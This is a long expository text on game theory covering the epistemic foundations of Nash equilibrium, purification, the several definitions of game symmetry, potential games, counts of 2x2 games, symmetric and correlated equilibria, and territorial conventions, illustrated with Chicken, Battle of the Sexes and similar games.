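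Let φ be the row player's conjecture about the column player, and ψ the column player's conjecture about the row player. The theorem for two players is that if they mutually know

- the game, including both payoff matrices,
- that both players are rational, and
- that their conjectures are φ and ψ,

then (ψ, φ) is a Nash equilibrium of the game.

To prove this, suppose ψ gives positive probability to some row. The column player knows that the row player is rational, and also knows the row player's payoffs and conjecture φ. The column player can therefore consider this row possible only if it is a best response to φ. By the same argument, every column to which φ gives positive probability is a best response to ψ. By the best-response condition, (ψ, φ) is an equilibrium.

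The conclusion is about the players' conjectures, and their actions may not form an equilibrium. Suppose that in a pure coordination game each player thinks the other is equally likely to go to either of two places, and each knows that the other thinks this. These conjectures form the mixed equilibrium. Both players are then indifferent between the two places, so one can rationally go to the first while the other goes to the second.

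Actions, by contrast, form an equilibrium by definition if both players are rational and each knows their own payoffs and the other's action. Neither player has to know that the other is rational. In an example from Aumann and Brandenburger, both players in a Hi-Lo game choose low and each knows that the other will, but the row player assigns probability 1/2 to the column player being irrational.

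The theorem is seriously limited as an explanation because it assumes mutual knowledge of the conjectures, which is much of what needed explaining. If two people trying to meet both know that each expects the other at the first place, they have already solved their problem. If one expects to meet at the first place and the other at the second, both can be rational, but the theorem does not apply. Aumann and Brandenburger accept that this knowledge is a strong assumption, though they think it can arise, as when a car buyer knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain and so may know what he expects. They call their approach descriptive and do not try to explain why players hold the beliefs they do.

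Shared beliefs might arise because, as Harsanyi held, people with the same information should form the same assessment. But in pure coordination the payoffs favour neither place, so the obvious shared assessment gives each place probability 1/2. If the players choose with those probabilities, they meet only half the time.

### Rationality and inheritance

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, derive equilibrium without assuming that players know each other's conjectures. They consider rules that pick out a set of plausible actions for each player, both in the full game and in every smaller game obtained by removing actions. They impose two conditions on such a rule:

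- Rationality requires that a single belief about the opponent makes all of a player's plausible actions best responses.
- Inheritance requires that plausible actions remain plausible after some or all of the implausible ones are removed.

This version of rationality is stronger than the one behind rationalizability, which allows a different belief for each action. In the 3 × 2 game from the previous section, each of the three rows is a best response to some belief about the column player, and all three are rationalizable. But no belief gives all three the same expected payoff, so no single belief justifies them all and they cannot all be plausible.

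To see how the conditions lead to equilibrium, suppose we remove only the column player's implausible actions. The row player's plausible actions are still plausible, by inheritance, so by rationality they are all best responses to a single belief over the plausible columns. Removing only the row player's implausible actions instead gives a belief over the plausible rows to which all the plausible columns are best responses. These two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. In a generic game, meaning one that is nondegenerate and stays so when actions are removed, the plausible sets are exactly the supports of that equilibrium.

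In Hi-Lo, three rules meet both conditions. One makes only high plausible for both players, another makes only low plausible, and the third makes both actions plausible. These sets of plausible actions are the supports of the game's three equilibria, and Brandl and Brandt conclude that which equilibrium the players settle on is "a matter of convention". They therefore narrow the possibilities but do not explain how two players come to share a convention, even when one equilibrium is better for both.

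In some games, no rule meets both conditions. Brandl and Brandt give a 4 × 3 game with a single equilibrium where removing one row leaves only one plausible pair of actions, and removing another row instead leaves only a different pair. Inheritance then requires both pairs to be plausible when both rows are removed, but no single belief justifies both of the column player's actions. The result is strongest for generic zero-sum games, where exactly one rule meets the conditions. That rule selects the supports of the unique equilibrium but does not determine the probabilities. In Matching Pennies, for example, heads and tails are both plausible, but the two conditions do not require a player to choose each half the time.

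### Why anyone would randomise in the right proportions

An old objection to mixed equilibria is that an indifferent player has no reason to randomise in the right proportions. In Battle of the Sexes, the row player would do just as well going to the first event with probability 1/10 as with the 2/3 that the equilibrium requires. Harsanyi thought such equilibria were potentially unstable because players have so many equally good alternatives.

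Harsanyi replied in 1973, with an argument now called purification, that a payoff matrix is only an approximation. Real preferences vary slightly from one occasion to the next, and each player knows their own preferences better than the other's. Suppose that in Battle of the Sexes the row player gets 2 + εs from meeting at the first event, where ε is a small positive number and s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the row player knows s. The column player similarly gets 2 + εt from meeting at the second event and is the only one who knows t. The other payoffs stay the same.

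Suppose each player goes to their favourite event when their own s or t is above some threshold c. The row player then expects to find the column player at the first event with probability c and at the second with probability 1 − c. Going to the first event pays c(2 + εs) on average, and going to the second pays 1 − c. At the threshold s = c, these must be equal:

c(2 + εc) = 1 − c, or εc² + 3c = 1.

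As ε approaches 0, c approaches 1/3, so each player goes to their favourite event with a probability approaching 2/3, as in the mixed equilibrium. With ε = 0.1, the probability is already about 0.670. Yet neither player randomises, because each has a definite best choice except exactly at the threshold. The choice looks random only to someone who does not know the player's mood that day.

Harsanyi showed that almost all equilibria can be interpreted in this way, as strict pure-strategy equilibria of a game with slightly fluctuating payoffs. This answers the complaint about proportions, but it does not show that players will reach a mixed equilibrium. In the example, the row player's threshold is optimal only if the column player uses the matching threshold. Purification also works for the mixed equilibrium of Hi-Lo, even though both players would do better by coordinating on either action.

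Aumann and Brandenburger avoid the complaint by treating a player's mixed strategy as the other player's conjecture about that player's action, so nobody has to randomise. But the equilibrium then predicts less about what people do. In the mixed equilibrium of Battle of the Sexes, both players are indifferent between their two actions, so any of the four outcomes is consistent with their conjectures.

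## The different things payoff symmetry can mean

Informally, a two-player game is symmetric if it looks the same to both players. Game theorists have defined this precisely in several ways, which give different answers even for familiar games. For example, neither Matching Pennies nor Battle of the Sexes is symmetric by the usual definition, but the players can swap places in both by Nash's definition.

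### Interchangeable players and shared payoffs

In a symmetric game, both players have the same list of actions, and the payoff from playing i against j does not depend on who plays i. In matrix terms, b_ij = a_ji, or B = Aᵀ. According to Plan's *Symmetric n-player games* (2017), von Neumann and Morgenstern stated this condition for zero-sum games, and later authors extended it to other two-player games.

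A common-payoff game satisfies B = A instead, so both players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Neither condition implies the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric but not common-payoff, because when one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. For a common-payoff game that is not symmetric, suppose two colleagues are producing a document that one should write and the other should edit, and the row player is the better writer. Both have the payoff matrix [0 2; 1 0], with writing as the first action. Each gets 2 if the row player writes and the column player edits, but only 1 if they swap roles. Pure coordination and Hi-Lo satisfy both conditions, because B = A and A equals its own transpose.

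The two conditions are easier to confuse when there are more players. In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published a definition of symmetry for any number of players. For two players it amounts to B = Aᵀ, but for three or more it also forces all the players to have identical payoffs, as Ham (2013) proves in *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*. Many later papers repeat the definition, although Maskin told Ham that this consequence was unintended.

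### Symmetric zero-sum games

A zero-sum game has B = −A. If it is also symmetric, then Aᵀ = −A, so every entry on the diagonal is zero and players who choose the same action tie. Rock-paper-scissors is an example:

A = [0 −1 1; 1 0 −1; −1 1 0].

The value of a symmetric zero-sum game is always 0. If both players use the strategy x, the row player expects xᵀAx. This equals xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx because Aᵀ = −A, so it must be 0. Neither player can therefore guarantee more than 0, since the other might be using the same strategy.

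Matching Pennies pays the row player 1 when the coins match, so its diagonal is not zero and the game is not symmetric in this sense. With two actions per player, a symmetric zero-sum game has the form [0 −k; k 0]. Unless k is zero, the same action is better for each player whatever the opponent does. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, note that every symmetric 2 × 2 zero-sum game therefore has a pure equilibrium, which Matching Pennies lacks.

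There are two simple ways to build a symmetric zero-sum game out of another game. In von Neumann's method, the players play a zero-sum game twice, swapping roles between rounds and learning nothing about the first round until the end. In Matching Pennies, each player would try to match in one round and mismatch in the other. The other method starts from any symmetric game and assumes the players care only about the difference between their payoffs, which turns the payoff matrix A into A − Aᵀ. For the Stag Hunt this is [0 −3; 3 0], so a hunter who only wants to do better than the other will hunt hares.

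### Nash's definition and the renaming of actions

Nash's 1951 paper has a more general definition. A symmetry, or automorphism, of a game is a relabelling of all the pure strategies that leaves the payoffs unchanged. It must send the strategies of one player to the strategies of one player, but this may be the other player. Suppose it swaps the players, sending row i to column σ(i) and column j to row τ(j). The outcome (i, j) then becomes the outcome in row τ(j) and column σ(i), and the players' payoffs must change places:

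b_τ(j)σ(i) = a_ij and a_τ(j)σ(i) = b_ij.

If σ and τ leave the numbering of the actions alone, this reduces to B = Aᵀ.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, describe a less obvious symmetry of Matching Pennies. It swaps the players and reverses the column player's actions, but not the row player's. Two heads, where the row player wins, becomes tails for the row player and heads for the column player, where the column player wins. A 2 × 2 game has eight possible relabellings, because each can swap the players or not and reverse each player's actions or not. Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Linear Representation of Symmetric Games*, checked all eight for Matching Pennies and found four symmetries: the relabelling that changes nothing, the one that reverses both coins, and two that swap the players and reverse one coin.

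Battle of the Sexes is closer to being symmetric in the ordinary sense. As written, B is not Aᵀ, because the row player prefers the first event and the column player the second. But suppose we call each player's actions "my favourite" and "yours", in that order. The matrices become

A = [0 2; 1 0], B = [0 1; 2 0],

and now B = Aᵀ. Cao and Yang (2018), in *Symmetric games revisited*, call a game like this "renaming symmetric".

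No renaming of actions makes Matching Pennies symmetric in this way. Reversing one player's coin turns A into −A, and reversing both leaves A unchanged. Both versions of A equal their own transposes, but B is always the negative of A, so B never equals the transpose of A. In Battle of the Sexes, exchanging the players and their favourite events twice returns every action to itself. In Matching Pennies, doing the swap twice turns heads into tails for both players, so there is no consistent way to pair each of the row player's actions with one of the column player's.

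The seven example games compare as follows. The last column counts all of Nash's symmetries, including the one that changes nothing.

| Game | B = Aᵀ | B = Aᵀ after renaming | Some symmetry swaps the players | B = A | Symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | yes | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Chicken | yes | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Pure coordination | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
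| Hi-Lo | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| Battle of the Sexes | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Matching Pennies | no | no | yes | no | 4 |

Renaming can also turn a coordination game into an anti-coordination game, in which players want to choose differently, or the reverse. As with pure coordination earlier, this can be done by reversing only the column player's actions. The two colleagues' matrix [0 2; 1 0], for instance, becomes [2 0; 0 1], the matrix of Hi-Lo. Similarly, two cars that meet on a narrow north-south road pass safely if both drivers keep to their own left. Described this way, the drivers must do the same thing, but described by compass direction, one must take the east side and the other the west. Whether two players are "doing the same thing" therefore depends on names that apply to both players' actions, which the matrices do not include. The idea of a symmetric equilibrium,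 in which both players use the same strategy, also relies on such names.

### Units of utility and ordinal symmetry

Doubling the column player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives B = [6 10; 0 2]. No best response changes, but B is no longer the transpose of A. The damage is harder to spot in an example from Cheng and Liu:

A = [2 4; 6 4], B = [3 9; 6 6].

If we multiply the row player's payoffs by 3 and the column player's by 2, the matrices become [6 12; 18 12] and [6 18; 12 12], which are transposes of each other. Cheng and Liu call such a game weighted symmetric.

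Since the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, whether B = Aᵀ holds depends partly on the scales the modeller chose. A test independent of that choice is whether some pair of scales makes the equation true. If so, the players have matching preferences, meaning that each ranks the gambles open to them just as the other would in the same position. It does not follow that a crash in Chicken is equally bad for both drivers, or that an outcome in which both get 3 is fair. Those conclusions would require comparing the two people's utilities, which the matrices alone do not allow.

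Ordinal symmetry is a weaker condition that concerns only the order of each player's payoffs. In an example from a game theory glossary, *Ordinally Symmetric Game*, A = [1 0; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 1 8]. The transpose of A is Aᵀ = [1 3; 0 4]. Replacing each number with its rank, from 1 for the lowest to 4 for the highest, turns both Aᵀ and B into [2 3; 1 4].

Pure equilibria depend only on the order of each player's payoffs, so in an ordinally symmetric game they still lie on the diagonal or come in mirror-image pairs. Mixed equilibria need not be symmetric. For example, if the column player's payoff when both choose high in Hi-Lo rises from 2 to 10, the game is still ordinally symmetric, but in the mixed equilibrium the row player chooses high with probability 1/11 and the column player with probability 1/3.

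### Classifying the symmetric games with two actions

Adding a constant to a column of A does not change the row player's best responses. This is enough to sort the symmetric 2 × 2 games into a few types. Let A = [a b; c d] and B = Aᵀ. Subtract c from the first column of A and b from the second, and make the corresponding changes to the rows of B. Both matrices become

[a − c 0; 0 d − b].

The entry a − c is what a player gains by choosing the first action instead of the second when the other player chooses the first. The entry d − b is the gain from choosing the second action when the other player chooses the second. If neither is zero, there are three cases:

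- **Both positive.** Each player wants to match the other. This is coordination, with two pure equilibria on the diagonal.
- **Both negative.** Each player wants to differ from the other. This is anti-coordination, with two pure equilibria off the diagonal.
- **Opposite signs.** One action is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose it.

In the first two cases there is also a mixed equilibrium. A player is indifferent when the other chooses the first action with probability p, where (a − c)p = (d − b)(1 − p). This gives

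p = (d − b) / (a − c + d − b),

which agrees with the mixed equilibria found earlier. The example games fall into the following types:

| Game | a − c | d − b | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −2 | 1 | second action dominant |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | 3 | coordination |
| Chicken | −1 | −9 | anti-coordination |
| Pure coordination | 1 | 1 | coordination |
| Hi-Lo | 2 | 1 | coordination |
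| Battle of the Sexes, renamed | −1 | −2 | anti-coordination |

With its strategies renamed, Battle of the Sexes is the same type of game as Chicken. In both, one player has to give way, and each would prefer the other to do it. Matching Pennies does not fit any of the three types. The same subtractions turn A into [2 0; 0 2] but B into [−2 0; 0 −2], because the row player wants to match and the column player does not. When B = Aᵀ, the two reduced matrices are identical, so they cannot have opposite signs like this.

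The reduced game has the same equilibria as the original but, as the Stag Hunt showed earlier, not the same payoffs. In the reduced version of Chicken, with matrix [−1 0; 0 −9], both players get 0 whenever exactly one of them swerves. The drivers no longer care who gives way, although that was the whole conflict in the original game. The reduced matrix is useful for finding equilibria but does not show which of them the players would prefer. It does, however, contain the numbers needed to compare the equilibria by risk, a − c and d − b.

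### Potential games

After the reduction, both players have the same matrix. So every symmetric 2 × 2 game has the same best responses as some common-payoff game, even when the players' interests conflict. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied games with this kind of structure in 1996 and called them potential games. A bimatrix game has an exact potential if there is a single matrix P such that

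a_ij − a_kj = P_ij − P_kj and b_ij − b_il = P_ij − P_il

for all rows i and k and all columns j and l. In other words, whenever one player switches actions, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The players' payoffs may still differ from P, and Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, writes each of them as P plus a term that depends only on the other player's action.

The reduced matrix is a potential for any symmetric 2 × 2 game. For the Prisoner's Dilemma it is [−2 0; 0 1] or, equivalently, [0 2; 2 3] after adding 2 to every entry. Starting from mutual cooperation, one player's defection raises the potential from 0 to 2, and the other's raises it from 2 to 3. Each switch raises the payoff of the player who makes it, but both players end up with less than they had at the start, so a potential represents players' incentives and not their welfare.

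Every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium, because no player can gain by leaving the cell where the potential P is largest. If the players take turns switching to better actions, P rises each time. The game has finitely many cells, so the switching must stop, and it can do so only at a pure equilibrium. In Matching Pennies it never stops. Starting from two heads, the column player gains 2 by switching to tails, then the row player gains 2 by switching to tails, and after two more switches they are back at two heads. A potential would have to rise by 8 over this cycle and also return to its original value, so Matching Pennies has no potential.

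A more direct test comes from Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, who splits a game into parts according to whose choices affect the payoffs. A two-player game has a potential exactly when the players have identical payoffs in the part where both choices matter. With two actions per player, this amounts to the equation

a_11 − a_12 − a_21 + a_22 = b_11 − b_12 − b_21 + b_22.

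Transposing a matrix only exchanges the two middle terms, so the equation holds for every symmetric game. It also holds for Battle of the Sexes, where both sides equal 3, because renaming actions does not affect whether a potential exists. It fails for Matching Pennies, where the two sides are 4 and −4. Doubling one player's payoffs in a game that satisfies the equation usually makes the equation fail, but the game still has a weighted potential, in which each player's gains are a fixed positive multiple of the changes in P.

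With three or more actions, a symmetric game may have no potential. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric but has no pure equilibrium, so it cannot have a potential. Duersch and colleagues show that a symmetric zero-sum game has an exact potential only if each payoff is the sum of one term for the player's own action and another for the opponent's. In that case, a player's best action is the same whatever the opponent does.

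### Common and opposed interests

Another way to look for shared interests is to split the payoffs themselves. For any bimatrix game, let

C = (A + B)/2 and D = (A − B)/2.

Let C = (A + B)/2 and D = (A − B)/2, so that A = C + D and B = C − D. The game is then the sum of a common-payoff game, where both players receive C, and a zero-sum game, where the row player receives D and the column player receives −D. In a symmetric game, B = Aᵀ, so D = (A − Aᵀ)/2. The matrix A − Aᵀ gives the row player's payoffs when both players care only about the difference between their original payoffs.

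For the Prisoner's Dilemma,

C = [3 2.5; 2.5 1] and D = [0 −2.5; 2.5 0].

In the common part, the row player loses by defecting whatever the other player does, by 0.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 against a defector. In the opposed part, defecting gains 2.5 in either case. Defection is therefore better overall, but only because the gain in the opposed part is larger than the loss in the common part.

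Battle of the Sexes splits into a common part, C = [1.5 0; 0 1.5], which is a game of pure coordination, and an opposed part, D = [0.5 0; 0 −0.5], which reflects who gets their favourite event. In Chicken, C = [0 0; 0 −10] contains only the shared interest in avoiding a crash, while D = [0 −1; 1 0] rewards going straight. C is zero in Matching Pennies, while D is zero in pure coordination and Hi-Lo.

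These results depend on the units of utility. If the column player's payoffs in Matching Pennies double, C becomes [−0.5 0.5; 0.5 −0.5], as if the players now had a shared interest in showing different sides, although neither player's preferences have changed. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) uses the decomposition for games in which the players can make monetary side payments. Utility is then transferable between them, so adding and subtracting their payoffs makes sense. Without some such basis for comparing payoffs, the decomposition reflects the scaling of the matrices more than the players' preferences.

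### Why some authors count 144 games and others 78

Sources often say that 12 of the 144 possible 2 × 2 games are symmetric. The figure applies to strict ordinal games, in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties and only the ranking matters. Each player has 4! = 24 possible rankings, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of matrices. Swapping the two rows or the two columns does not change the game, so each game appears four times among these pairs, which leaves 144 distinct games. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) explains that the 144 games also correspond to pairs of payoff patterns, with 12 possible patterns for each player.

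In a symmetric game, B = Aᵀ, so the row player's ranking determines the whole game. There are 24 possible rankings, but renaming both players' actions at once pairs them up, leaving 12 distinct games. By the classification above, three of these are coordination games, three are anti-coordination games and six have a dominant action. Only one of the six is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the second action is dominant, then c > a and d > b. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players must also prefer the outcome in which neither uses the dominant action, so a > d. The only ranking that satisfies all three inequalities is c > a > d > b.

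Other authors also treat two games as the same if they differ only in which player is called the row player. This leaves the 12 symmetric games unchanged and groups the other 132 into 66 pairs, for a total of 66 + 12 = 78. *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game* (2023) credits this count to a 1966 paper by Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer. Both counts are correct, but 144 is convenient when it matters which player is in which position, and 78 when listing the distinct kinds of interaction.

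In 2005, Goforth and Robinson arranged the 144 games in a 12 × 12 grid, with similar games next to one another and the symmetric games along one diagonal. According to *TMGBench* (2024), a benchmark that uses this arrangement to test language models' strategic reasoning, 108 of the games have one pure equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none. None of the last 18 is symmetric, since every symmetric 2 × 2 game has a pure equilibrium.

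Ruling out ties excludes many games. Of the seven example games, only the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken have four distinct payoffs for each player. Pure coordination, where both players are indifferent between the two ways of meeting, is not among the 144. Marris and colleagues report that allowing ties raises the count to 1,413 games, or 726 if games that differ only by swapping the players are counted as one.

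### Detecting symmetries in larger games

When the players' actions share names, it is easy to check whether a game is symmetric by comparing each entry of B with the corresponding entry of Aᵀ. Finding a symmetry is much harder when the correspondence between actions isn't given. A game with n actions per player has 2(n!)² possible relabellings, which is eight for two actions and about 26 trillion for ten.

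Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether a game has any symmetry, other than leaving every label unchanged, is as hard as the same question about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph can be turned into a two-player game by giving each player one action for every point and making the payoffs depend only on whether the players choose the same point, two points joined by a line, or two points that are not joined. Any rearrangement of the points that preserves the pattern of lines then gives a symmetry of the game. The question is this hard even for two-player games that are zero-sum or in which both players always receive the same payoff.

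Deciding whether some symmetry swaps the players is equivalent to the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. Cao and Yang had conjectured this in 2018. No known algorithm solves graph isomorphism in time polynomial in the size of the graphs, though László Babai found one in 2016 that comes fairly close. Most researchers doubt that graph isomorphism is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem.

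The games where it is difficult to detect a symmetry that swaps the players are those with many repeated payoffs. If the entries of A are all different, and so are the entries of B, such a symmetry must send each entry of A to the equal entry of B. There is at most one way to do this, and a computer can check it quickly. Games with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never have such a symmetry, because a single mismatched entry rules it out.

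## Symmetric equilibria, and alike players who must act differently

Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium that all of the game's symmetries leave unchanged. If B = Aᵀ, swapping the players is one of those symmetries, so the game has an equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. But players who face the same problem sometimes need to act differently. In Chicken, both pure equilibria require one driver to swerve and the other to go straight, and the payoffs do not determine which driver does which.

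### Nash's symmetry theorem

The proof for B = Aᵀ reuses the existence map, which shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that do better than the player's current average. Suppose both players use x. The row player earns (Ax)_i from action i, and the column player earns (Bᵀx)_i, which is the same because Bᵀ = A. Both players also have the same average, xᵀAx, and therefore the same gain from each action, so the map sends (x, x) to another pair of the form (x′, x′). There is one such pair for each mixed strategy, so these pairs form a closed, bounded and convex set. By Brouwer's theorem the map has a fixed point in this set, and every fixed point of the map is an equilibrium.

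In Chicken, for example, if both drivers are certain to swerve, each would gain 1 by going straight. The map moves both to swerving with probability 1/2. Further steps also treat the drivers identically, so they can never reach an equilibrium in which only one of them swerves.

For other symmetries, Nash considered the set of strategy pairs that every symmetry leaves unchanged. The set is never empty, because it contains uniform randomisation by both players. Averages of such pairs also belong to it, so it is convex. The existence map does not depend on how players or actions are labelled, so it maps the set into itself, and Brouwer's theorem applies again.

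Griesmer, Hoffman and Robinson (1963), in *On Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, adapted Nash's proof to show that every game with B = Aᵀ has a symmetric equilibrium. They also showed that if the payoffs are rational numbers, there is a symmetric equilibrium whose probabilities are rational too. This can fail with three players. Nash analysed a poker game with rational payoffs whose only equilibrium has probabilities involving √321.

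The theorem has different consequences for the seven example games, depending on their symmetries:

| Game | Equilibria that every symmetry leaves unchanged | Equilibria that some symmetry changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | both defect (1, 1) | none |
| Stag Hunt | both stag (4, 4); both hare (3, 3); mixed (3, 3) | none |
| Chicken | mixed (−1/10, −1/10) | one swerves (−1, 1) or (1, −1) |
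| Pure coordination | mixed (1/2, 1/2) | both first (1, 1); both second (1, 1) |
| Hi-Lo | both high (2, 2); both low (1, 1); mixed (2/3, 2/3) | none |
| Matching Pennies | mixed (0, 0) | none |
| Battle of the Sexes | mixed (2/3, 2/3) | both first (2, 1); both second (1, 2) |

In pure coordination, both players use the same strategy in the equilibrium where they both go to the first place. But the game also has a symmetry that exchanges the two places, which turns this equilibrium into the one at the second place. Only the mixed equilibrium is unchanged by both symmetries, and its expected payoff is half that of the other two.

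The theorem thus guarantees neither a pure symmetric equilibrium nor a good one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the symmetric equilibrium is pure but bad for both players. In Chicken, pure coordination and Battle of the Sexes, the only equilibrium that respects all the symmetries is mixed. Both players would prefer a fair coin toss between the two pure equilibria to this mixed equilibrium.

### How often symmetric games have a pure equilibrium

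In a symmetric game with m actions per player, the best response to action j is the row with the largest entry in column j of the payoff matrix A. If the payoffs are random and have no ties, each of the m rows is equally likely to contain that entry. A symmetric pure equilibrium is an action that is a best response to itself. Each action has this property with probability 1/m, so the average number of symmetric pure equilibria is 1. An asymmetric pure equilibrium is a pair of different actions that are best responses to each other. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of different actions, and each is an equilibrium pair with probability 1/m², so the average number of equilibrium pairs is (m − 1)/(2m), which is just under 1/2 when m is large. Each pair gives two equilibria, depending on which player takes which action.

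Stanford (1996), in *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, proved that as m increases, the two counts approach Poisson distributions, which describe the number of rare events, with means 1 and 1/2. The probability that a game has neither kind of equilibrium approaches e^(−1.5), so the probability of at least one pure equilibrium approaches

1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.777.

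Without symmetry, each of the m² cells is an equilibrium with probability 1/m², so the average number of equilibria is again one. The probability of at least one equilibrium is lower than with symmetry, approaching 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.632 as m grows. According to *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game in expected polynomial time* (2025), the number of equilibria in games without symmetry has the same Poisson limit when the number of players grows instead.

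Small symmetric games are more likely to have a pure equilibrium. Those with two actions always have one, and those with three have one with probability 25/27. The exceptions have the same pattern of best responses as rock-paper-scissors.

In a large random symmetric game, the probability of a *symmetric* pure equilibrium is about 0.632, the same as the probability of any pure equilibrium in a large random game without symmetry. The probability of any pure equilibrium in the symmetric game is higher, at 0.777, because some symmetric games, like Chicken, have pure equilibria only where the players act differently. These make up about one in seven large random symmetric games.

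### The symmetric equilibrium of Chicken

In the symmetric equilibrium of Chicken, each driver swerves with probability 9/10. Against such an opponent,

swerving pays 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, and
going straight pays 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1.

Tewolde and colleagues use the same matrix and print the payoff as 0.1, but it should be −0.1. Both drivers swerve 81% of the time, exactly one swerves 18% of the time, and they crash 1% of the time. Each driver wins as often as they lose face, so the average loss of 0.1 comes entirely from the crashes.

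Making the crash worse raises the drivers' expected payoffs in this equilibrium. If a crash gives each driver a payoff of −c, where c is greater than 1, each swerves with probability 1 − 1/c and has an expected payoff of −1/c. With c = 100, they crash on average once in 10,000 meetings, and each has an expected payoff of −0.01.

Both drivers would do better on average by alternating between the pure equilibria, but in a single meeting they have no way to decide whose turn it is. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, points out that any argument for one of the asymmetric equilibria is equally an argument for the other. If two drivers who are alike both reason that "the more determined driver should go straight", and each takes this to mean themselves, they crash. Tewolde and colleagues similarly note that if each driver looks for an asymmetric equilibrium and picks the one they prefer,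 both go straight and get −10. Both would do much better in the symmetric equilibrium, even though it is inefficient.

### Correlated equilibrium

Like the couple who toss one coin together in Battle of the Sexes, the drivers can coordinate with a shared random signal. Suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, each with probability 1/2, and drivers go straight on green and swerve on red. The driver with the red light gets −1 but would get −10 by going straight, and the driver with the green light gets 1 but would get 0 by swerving, so neither gains by disobeying. They never crash, and each has an expected payoff of 0 before seeing the light.

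Robert Aumann generalised this idea in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, note that it appeared in the very first paper of the *Journal of Mathematical Economics*. Suppose a mediator draws a cell (i, j) with probability π_ij, then privately recommends row i to the row player and column j to the column player. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following the recommendation when the other does. For the row player, this means that

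Σ_j π_ij (a_ij − a_kj) ≥ 0

for every recommended row i and every alternative k. The column player's condition is the same with the roles exchanged. A Nash equilibrium (x, y) is the special case in which π_ij = x_i y_j, so that a player's own recommendation carries no information about the other's.

Private recommendations can give drivers a higher expected payoff than a public traffic light. In a milder version of Chicken, let A = [6 2; 7 0] and B = Aᵀ. The symmetric mixed equilibrium gives each driver about 4.67, and a traffic light that chooses between the pure equilibria gives 4.5 on average. Suppose instead that the mediator chooses each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability 1/3 and tells each driver only their own action. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving gives 4 on average and going straight gives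 3.5. A driver who hears "go straight" knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 instead of 6 by obeying. Each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. A traffic light could not get both drivers to swerve, because a driver who knew that the other was going to swerve would go straight.

In both examples, swapping the players leaves the probabilities π unchanged, even though the players often act differently. Symmetry therefore forces alike players into the mixed equilibrium only if they randomise independently. Someone has to provide the signal, however, or the players have to find one in their surroundings. In 1987 Aumann gave correlated equilibrium another interpretation that needs no mediator. If the players have the same prior probabilities for everything that may happen, including their own choices, and each always maximises expected payoff given what they know, then their actions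 follow a correlated equilibrium.

### Owners and intruders

Animals often contest a territory that one of them already occupies. In 1976 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker analysed how a difference of this kind can settle a contest even if it has no effect on the payoffs. Treat the contest as a game of Chicken, with going straight as fighting and swerving as retreating. If each animal is equally likely to be the owner or the intruder, a strategy is now a plan for both roles. Against an opponent that fights as owner and retreats as intruder, the four possible plans have these average payoffs:

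| Plan | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight as owner, retreat as intruder | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always retreat | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Always fight | 1 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Retreat as owner, fight as intruder | 0 | −10 | −5 |

The first plan is the unique best response to itself, so both animals can follow it in equilibrium. This equilibrium is symmetric in the larger game, but the animals act differently in any one contest. The role works like the traffic light, and the animals only have to notice which role each has.

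Nothing in the payoffs favours owners. The reverse plan, in which intruders fight and owners retreat, is just as stable once everyone follows it. A role cue thus settles who should give way in each contest, but does not explain how a population came to use one convention rather than the other. The cue also fails if both animals believe they are the owner.

Players who start out alike can use their past play to take different roles. Bhaskar considers a game like Battle of the Sexes that two alike players play on two successive evenings, without communicating. They randomise on the first evening. If they happen to meet, one has had their favourite event and the other has not, and they can use this difference to coordinate on the second evening. They could repeat the first event, which Bhaskar calls the bourgeois convention, or go to the other one, which he calls the egalitarian convention.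 If they missed each other, they randomise again.

With payoffs of 2 for meeting at one's favourite event and 1 for meeting at the other, the conventions give different incentives on the first evening. Under the egalitarian convention, a couple who meet that evening each get 3 over the two evenings, whichever event they meet at. Neither has a reason to hold out for their favourite, so each goes to it with probability 1/2, and they meet half the time. Under the bourgeois convention, if they meet on the first evening, the one whose favourite it is gets 4 in total and the other gets 2. Each therefore goes to their favourite with probability 5/7, and they meet 41% of the time. Each expects about 1.83 in total under the egalitarian convention and 1.62 under the bourgeois one, compared with 1.33 if they ignore the first evening.

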